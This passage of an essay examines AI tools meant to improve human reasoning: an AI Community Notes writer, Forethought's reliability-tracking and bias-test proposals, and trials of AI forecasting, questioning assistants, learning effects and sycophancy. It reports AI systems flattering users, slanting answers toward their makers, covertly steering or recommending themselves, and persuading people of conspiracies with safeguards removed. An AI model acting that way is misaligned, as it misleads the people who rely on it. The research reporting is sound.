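FLF also helped fund an AI system that writes Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under posts on X when enough readers with different views find them helpful. Young explains how it works in *World's First AI Community Note*. When enough users ask for a note on a post, one AI model searches the web and another drafts the note. The second model then checks that the linked page supports the draft, and rejects the draft if the post was sarcastic or the correction is minor. Human users vote on whether the note appears.

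The model often wrote that something hadn't happened when its brief search had found no report of it. Young therefore told it to write only what its source showed. In one of his examples, a post spreads a rumour that President Trump has died, and the model should write that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August 2025, with a link to the report, instead of calling the rumour false. CFAR's instructors had tried to teach people habits like this, and Young could add one to every copy of his program with a few lines of text.

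Young called his note writer "mediocre", and at the time X sent it only a small fraction of eligible posts. Even so, people saw its notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. Like the reviews of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, this figure doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, an FLF organiser wrote that people were continuing several of the fellowship's projects, in several cases with FLF's support. FLF hadn't decided whether to run another fellowship.

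### The chain restated for tools

The original strategy depended on five claims about training. For AI tools, they become:

1. The tool gives accurate answers.
2. It is also accurate about AI, including questions that nobody can check for years.
3. People whose choices matter use the tool, and trust it only as much as it deserves.
4. They do so before the important decisions.
5. Better answers lead to decisions that lower the risk.

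Accuracy is easier to test in a tool than in a person. Researchers can give the same question to a thousand copies of a model, change one instruction and compare the answers. Unlike human participants, the copies don't drop out or improve with practice between tests. Forethought adds that researchers can control what a model is trained on. If they train one only on text from before 2020, they can check its forecasts against what happened later.

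Reaching people is easier too, because users don't have to attend a four-day workshop or read several hundred essays. The cost per person depends on how many people share each answer. If a note costs ten cents and 10,000 people read it, the cost per reader is a thousandth of a cent. But Forethought also considered a tool that would highlight misleading rhetoric in whatever a person reads. For someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences a page, the tool would have to check 600 sentences an hour. At five requests to a model per sentence and 1,000 tokens per request (a token is a word or part of one), it would use 3 million tokens. An hour's reading could cost anything from one dollar to hundreds.

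Getting people to use the tools remains difficult. *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, by Goldhaber and Sourbut of FLF's staff, admits that many earlier projects of this kind achieved very little. They propose a shared public record of where claims come from and what people have said against them, and hope to raise the "epistemic waterline", a phrase that echoes the title of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay. Arbital had a similar ambition and failed because almost nobody would write for it. Goldhaber and Sourbut would have language models do most of the clerical work. They also expect few people to consult the record directly, and want chatbots, encyclopedias and social media sites to draw on it.

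This solves Arbital's shortage of writers but gives a lot of power to the companies that run the chatbots and sites. CFAR's interest in recruiting for AI safety could affect about 25 guests at a time, while a slant in a popular AI model could affect millions.

Forethought proposes looking for such a slant with a flip test. Researchers describe a safety failure to a model twice, once blaming the company that made the model and once blaming a rival. If the model is consistently more lenient towards its maker, it is biased. The test resembles Lord, Lepper and Preston's question about the opposite result. People have to imagine their answer to that question, but a model can judge each version in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other.

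Forethought also suggests making it illegal to pay a developer to give its AI a more favourable view of the payer. It is more cautious about laws against AI systems that state falsehoods, because governments could use such laws against political opponents.

### Reliability tracking, step by step

Reliability tracking is a good example of a tool that takes over work that rationality teachers once asked people to do. Suppose an official wants to know whether to believe a technology commentator who claims that a new AI model is safe. Forethought's proposed tool would do the following:

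1. It collects the commentator's past public statements. PredictionBook relied on people to type in predictions themselves, and most of its users stopped after fewer than five.
2. It picks a sample of claims, dates them and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises. This takes some of the judgment that Yudkowsky tried to teach when he told readers to ask what a belief leads them to expect. "This changes everything" predicts nothing in particular, while "half of all law firms will use this by June" can turn out false.
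3. It compares the facts with original sources and the predictions with what happened, and checks whether the commentator kept the promises. A person would have to remember each claim for months and then look up the result.
4. It gives a separate rating for each type of claim, and can point out that the commentator is reliable about product launches but not about safety. The official can look at individual verdicts and change the scoring method. Without the tool, she would have to keep the commentator's confident manner from influencing her.

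Many claims are too vague to score easily. Suppose the commentator was 90% sure that AI would be "doing most of the programming" at a certain company within a year. A year later, AI writes most of the code, but people still decide what to build and check the results. The prediction's Brier score is 0.01 if it counts as true and 0.81 if it counts as false.

Forethought's best guess is that the tool should average the score over the plausible meanings. If it gives a 70% weight to the reading on which the prediction came true, the score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for answering 50%. With the weights reversed, the score is 0.57, which is much worse. Whoever sets the weights can therefore change how reliable the commentator looks.

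Small samples are also a problem. Elicit's version of the idea is a label beside each person on social media, based on perhaps 300 of their claims. If 80% of those claims are true, chance would typically move the person's rating by about 2 percentage points. If only 12 of the claims are about AI safety, chance would typically move the rating on that subject by about 12 points. Claims about whether AI will eventually kill everyone would not count.

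People would also try to improve their ratings by saying only obvious things or deleting old mistakes. Forethought would respond by recording who makes interesting claims and who deletes past statements. It expects people with bad ratings to attack the tool, build rivals or sue, and it recommends publishing the method in detail. It estimates that assessing one person would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, which is reasonable if many readers use the result.

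Even a perfect rating of a commentator wouldn't tell the official whether this particular model is safe, because the commentator's argument about a new question may be better or worse than their record suggests. Yudkowsky's rule about writing the conclusion last covers such cases, but a person who relies on ratings may never learn it.

### How the tools could mislead people

Forethought has published some of the most serious objections to its own idea. It worries most about tools that steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing. Developers can check an AI system's forecasts against events, but they have no comparable check for its philosophical arguments. If they train it to produce explanations that people find helpful, it may learn to produce ones that are merely satisfying. CFAR made much the same mistake when it kept classes because its students liked them. Developers could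 have another AI system grade the explanations, but they would then need a way to check its grades.

Forethought's other main worry is that people will come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust. The tool might be designed to influence them covertly, or it might just be a mediocre product that arrived early. Either could keep its position by recommending itself and criticising its rivals, so Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect how the tools work. Inspection may not be enough to win trust. One reader of Forethought's newsletter feared that even if a tool was fair, half the public would think it was left-wing and the other half would think it was right-wing. He suggested building a separate language model for these projects and publishing all its training data.

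A tool that explains things well can also persuade people of false claims, so Forethought wants to measure how much better an AI system is at convincing people of true claims than of false ones. Suppose one assistant convinces 80% of its users when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, while another convinces 90% and 85%. The second convinces more people when it is right, but its users' agreement is almost no evidence that it is right. Salamon had a similar problem with internal double crux.

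Forethought is also somewhat worried that people who rely on AI will gradually lose their ability to reason critically. This would make its other worries more serious, because people who can't judge an argument are less likely to notice when a tool starts to mislead them. Refusing to use AI may not be realistic, because Stuhlmüller expects that people who make decisions without it will eventually be unable to compete with people who use it.

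A reader on LessWrong raised a different objection, that most of the task might be getting people to want accurate beliefs. Galef had come to a similar view after years of teaching at CFAR. An official who wants to hear that an AI model is safe can ignore a reliability rating as easily as a lesson on bias.

### Using both together

Some supporters of the workshops think CFAR should combine its techniques with AI. A donor to the restarted organisation wrote that from 2026 onward, being more rational was unlikely to be a "human technique" alone. He had asked Anthropic's Claude for timelines he could adjust while planning backwards from a goal, and they gave him a much better feel for his deadlines. He also found AI models very good at rough numerical estimates, and mentioned experiments that use them as mediators, like a helper in a double crux. He hadn't found AI very effective for Focusing,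 the technique Salamon still likes.

He had noticed that AI sometimes improved his thinking and sometimes fed his delusions. He suspected the difference had to do with independence of judgment, which CFAR's new classes try to strengthen. If so, people may need some training to use the tools well. He accepted that CFAR might prefer to concentrate on people, and suggested that a different centre could combine the training with AI tools.

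## Trials of AI reasoning assistants

Researchers have now run a number of controlled trials that can test the donor's impression that AI sometimes improved his thinking and sometimes fed his delusions. The trials also bear on whether four lessons from training people hold for AI tools. First, people improve when they practice and get feedback on whether they were right. Second, changing the task usually helps more than urging people to be careful, since warnings leave most biases in place. Third, help with one problem doesn't necessarily teach people to solve the next. Fourth, people may enjoy a lesson that doesn't help them.

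### Forecasting with a good adviser and a bad one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether a language model could make ordinary people better forecasters. In November 2023 they recruited 1,152 people online and asked them to forecast six numbers more than five weeks ahead, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. They randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants:

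- GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, with instructions to act as a superforecaster. These told it to start from base rates, weigh the arguments on both sides and give a range.
- The same model with instructions to ignore base rates and be overconfident.
- An older, weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts.

The researchers dropped people who failed an attention check or never used their assistant, which left 991 participants. The table shows errors, so lower is better, in units of the spread among people with the weaker model.

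| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Superforecaster | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Compared with the weaker model, the superforecaster assistant reduced people's errors by 24%, and the overconfident assistant reduced them by 28%. This is odd, because the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were worse than the superforecaster assistant's on all six questions. When the researchers asked for forecasts directly, the overconfident assistant overestimated the number of refugees and migrants by 471%, and the superforecaster assistant by 20%.

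A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, partly explains this puzzling result. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price and answered far too low. Those with the overconfident assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the correct value. Without this question, the superforecaster assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. But the researchers excluded the question only after seeing the results, so another trial is needed to establish which assistant helps more.

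Even on this reading, the overconfident assistant helped. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people may benefit just from talking a question through with a model that is willing to discuss numbers. Another possible explanation is that any rough figure, even a biased one, keeps people from giving wild answers. The last column of the table fits this second explanation. People with the overconfident assistant made more accurate individual forecasts than people with the weaker model, but their median forecast was almost twice as far from the truth. Taking the median can't remove an error that everyone got from the same source. If everyone in a ministry used the same assistant, each person's forecasts could improve while their combined forecast got worse. The pattern is fragile, though, because the overconfident group had the best median of the three when the Bitcoin question was included.

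Every group used AI, so the trial can't rule out that the weaker model made people worse at forecasting. Participants also made each forecast without learning how the previous one had turned out, so the trial tested advice rather than practice.

### AI forecasters by the end of 2026

Feedback is easier to give to an AI forecaster than to a person. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, developers can wipe an AI system's memory, give it a snapshot of old data and have it forecast the same past event again with different instructions. The method works only if the model's training data does not include the outcome.

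AI forecasts have improved quickly. Schoenegger and Park found in 2023 that GPT-4, working alone, did not significantly beat a forecaster with no information. The Forecasting Research Institute has since tracked progress with ForecastBench, which takes questions from forecasting sites and from public data such as share prices. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters could be due to chance.

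A serious weakness of the comparison is that the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and uses a statistical method to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also accepts that its estimate gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

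Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same new questions. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the professionals gave the true outcome a 61% probability when the bots gave it 50%.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
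|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The bot team consisted of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1, so getting good AI forecasts requires knowing which bots to use. In September 2026 an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best human forecasters.

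These results support the lesson about feedback for AI systems, though much of the progress came from better underlying models. Applying the lesson to users is still an analogy, because none of these contests tested whether people become better forecasters when an AI system scores their predictions over several months.

The scores also come from questions that resolve soon. AI policymakers more often need to know what would happen if they acted, such as whether government licensing of large AI models would make accidents rarer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Experts thought in late 2026 that AI systems still trailed the top superforecasters.

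Even an accurate answer to an "if" question can mislead. Suppose governments tend to pass licensing laws after seeing warning signs. An AI system could then correctly forecast more accidents in countries with such laws, and a minister might wrongly conclude that licensing causes accidents.

### What a person adds

A person using an AI reasoning assistant makes the final judgment, which may be a mistake if the AI is already more accurate than they are. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, people tended to make its results worse because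 they couldn't tell when to overrule it. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly tested older kinds of AI.

A small pilot with newer models, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), found much the same. In it, 78 adults from Berkeley answered forecasting questions from a betting market, some of them using AI. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had used it. Scores are on the newer Brier scale.

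| Group | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone | – | 0.055 |

People who had AI had an average score of about 0.136, hardly better than people without it and far worse than the AI models alone. Those who already had a guess did worst, which suggests they used the AI to confirm it. The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI beat the models' average, though that difference could be due to chance. They also scored higher on intellectual humility and curiosity, while intelligence made almost no difference to people's accuracy with AI.

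This resembles Galef's view that attitude matters more than technique. But Ming did not assign people to a way of working, so the nine might have forecast well however they worked. The groups were also too small to show much.

Another approach is to divide the cases between people and AI instead of having both judge each one. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which people and an AI checked whether statements were true. The researchers used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold and a majority vote of human raters otherwise. This gave the right answer 90.4% of the time, about 3% better than the AI alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 90.7%, when the raters were shown the search results and evidence the AI had found. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made the results worse.

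### Questions, counterarguments and delays

That last result suggests that what an assistant shows, and when, can matter as much as its accuracy. Several trials have compared assistants that give an answer with assistants that make the user do some of the reasoning.

Danry and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether short arguments were logically sound. For example, someone might argue that new AI models are safe because one of them passed its safety tests. An assistant can explain that one model's result is weak evidence about the others, or it can ask whether the others would pass just because this one did. People who got questions spotted flawed arguments more accurately than people who got explanations. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a study of chatbots for essay writers, discusses this result and cautions that more research is needed on using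 questions in longer writing and revision.

Two assistants can also argue against each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people about stories they couldn't read. When two AI models argued for opposite answers using quotations from the story, people chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They also did better than people who heard from only one AI model, which might be arguing for the wrong answer. This result is more encouraging than that of Ought's experiment with film reviews, in which the second expert could add quotations but not explain an objection. But the answer to each question was known and could be found in the story, which isn't true of questions about future AI systems.

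Delaying the answer can help too. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people suggestions from a simulated AI system about how to make meals healthier. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to get it. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation.

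Ming also tried an AI model that prompted people to reason but never gave an answer. Among the 30 people who used it, those who would probably have copied an answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. The share who reasoned back and forth was 30%, compared with 21% in the main trial, but the sample was too small for that difference to mean much. This was also the weakest of Ming's models, so the result doesn't show how well a strong model would do in this role.

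These trials support the view that changing the task affects how well people judge AI advice. None of them included a comparison group that was only warned to be careful, so the claim that changing the task works better than a warning still rests on research from before these assistants existed.

### One question, two designs

In an invented example, an adviser to a state governor asks an AI model on 1 May whether a bill on AI safety testing will pass by 30 June. The model follows the instructions that Metaculus publishes for its own bots, including one to give extra weight to the status quo. The Good Judgment Project's forecasting training included similar advice.

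The answer-giver searches the news and reports:

1. There are 60 days left.
2. If nothing changes, the bill will not pass.
3. It could fail because the legislature runs out of time.
4. It could pass if the leadership brings it to a vote early.
5. The probability is 22%.

The adviser can check the dates and read the news stories, but she can't check how the AI model got from them to 22%, because a forecast of 12% or 40% could follow the same four sentences. She can also check whether the model has been well calibrated on similar questions, but she would need many resolved questions of the same kind and would learn little about why this bill might fail.

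The questioner gives no forecast. It takes her through the problem instead:

1. It asks how often bills at this stage on 1 May have passed by the end of June. She looks up 40 earlier bills and finds that 12 passed, or 30%.
2. It asks what is different about this one. She says that the governor supports it, and raises her estimate to 50%.
3. It asks how many of the bills that failed also had the governor's support. She finds that the governor supported nine of the 12 that passed and 14 of the 28 that failed. Of the 23 bills with support, 39% passed, so she comes down from 50% to 39%.
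4. It asks her to imagine that the bill has failed and explain why. She looks at the calendar and finds that the session ends on 15 June and that a committee has not yet scheduled its hearing. She settles on 30%.

Here she can check every step, and she has learned that a hearing in the next two weeks would be good news. To answer the third question, she looked at the bills that failed, which is the kind of evidence that considering the opposite is meant to bring up. But she can't see which useful questions the assistant left out, and a series of questions can lead her towards a conclusion just as an argument can. The work might take an hour instead of a minute, and her estimate of 30% may be less accurate than the 22% from the assistant that gives answers.

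An assistant that gives answers is therefore the better choice where it has a long record on similar questions. An assistant that asks questions has more to offer where nobody can keep such a record, as with most questions about whether advanced AI will be catastrophic. This conclusion is inferred from the assistants' design, and none of these trials tested it. A combined version would have the user write down an estimate first, then see the AI model's forecast and work out why the two differ.

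### Tested without the assistant

The best evidence that getting help from AI is not the same as learning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which reports a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. They practised with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. All of them then took a test without AI.

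| Practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | About the same |

These figures come from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. The tutor version avoided the harm, which is further evidence that design matters. But pupils who used it learned no more than pupils who worked alone, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems, so the practice results alone would have exaggerated the tutor's benefit. According to Knowledge at Wharton, pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

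Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who worked with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. FutureEd's *From the Field* cites a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as more evidence that AI leads students to skip the effort that learning requires. The working paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

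All of these people were learning something new. The evidence that people lose skills they already have from using AI is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started to use AI to find growths during some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28% of the time before AI was introduced and 22% of the time afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the doctors' patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

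Whether people need to learn the skill themselves depends on the job. A driver with a better fuel label doesn't need to learn the arithmetic behind it, and an official with a reliable AI forecaster may not need to forecast well herself. She still needs her own judgment when the tool has no track record or starts to mislead her. The original strategy also aimed to produce people who could reason about a new danger, and the school trial suggests that giving people answers would be a poor way to teach that.

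AI can still change people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. Discussing the evidence reduced people's confidence in their theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

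Many such people shifted their views when they got facts that addressed their own reasons, which counts against the idea that they simply don't want the truth. A general lesson on bias can't address each person's reasons. But the result doesn't show that they learned to judge the next theory better. *Critical Inker* (2026), a study of a writing tool that asks questions, cites research in which conversations with AI reduced belief in misinformation but did not give people a lasting ability to recognise it.

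The method's effect also depends on who instructs the AI model. In the later *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) told a model to argue for a conspiracy theory instead of against it. With its safeguards removed, the model could raise people's belief about as much as it could lower it. This counts against Forethought's hope that AI will be much better at convincing people of true claims than of false ones.

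### Flattery and certainty

Companies usually judge an assistant partly by whether people like it and come back. That can reward flattery, because people like assistants that agree with them.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Some chatbots flattered people by agreeing with them, and others disagreed. After a short conversation with a flattering chatbot, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. Disagreement had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbots and thought they were unbiased, but thought the disagreeing ones were highly biased. The experiments didn't measure accuracy, so they don't show whether disagreement brought anyone closer to the truth.

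Flattery has a similar effect in personal disputes. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those given a flattering model rated themselves about 1.1 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

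*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how an assistant can make people overconfident without saying anything false. The researchers gave 557 people a version of the number puzzle that Harry sets Hermione in Yudkowsky's novel. Suppose a woman thinks the rule is equally likely to be "numbers that go up by two" or "any increasing numbers". She asks for examples and gets 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14. Suppose also that one in ten increasing sets goes up by two. If the assistant had picked the examples at random from all the sets that fit the rule, they would favour "up by two" by 100 to 1, and she could be 99% sure of it. But if it chose them to match her guess of "up by two", she would have seen the same examples under either rule, so she should still be only 50% sure.

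In the experiment, an ordinary chatbot hindered people from discovering the true rule and raised their confidence about as much as one instructed to flatter them. A chatbot can therefore have these effects even if the company that makes it doesn't intend it to flatter anyone. People who saw random examples of the true rule were about five times as likely to discover it.

The lesson about pleasing people has the most consistent support of the four. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' trial gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice. Users of Ming's questioning model rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10. Salamon wrote that CFAR's instructors relied on the same weak feedback when they kept the classes that students enjoyed. A company with millions of users can follow that feedback much faster.

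Forethought suggests having people talk to an AI system about a topic and then answer questions about related matters. If they do worse than people who had no conversation, the system may be misleading them. This check doesn't depend on what users like. Researchers could run it with AI as the topic, using questions with known answers, such as what outside testers found when they examined a particular model.
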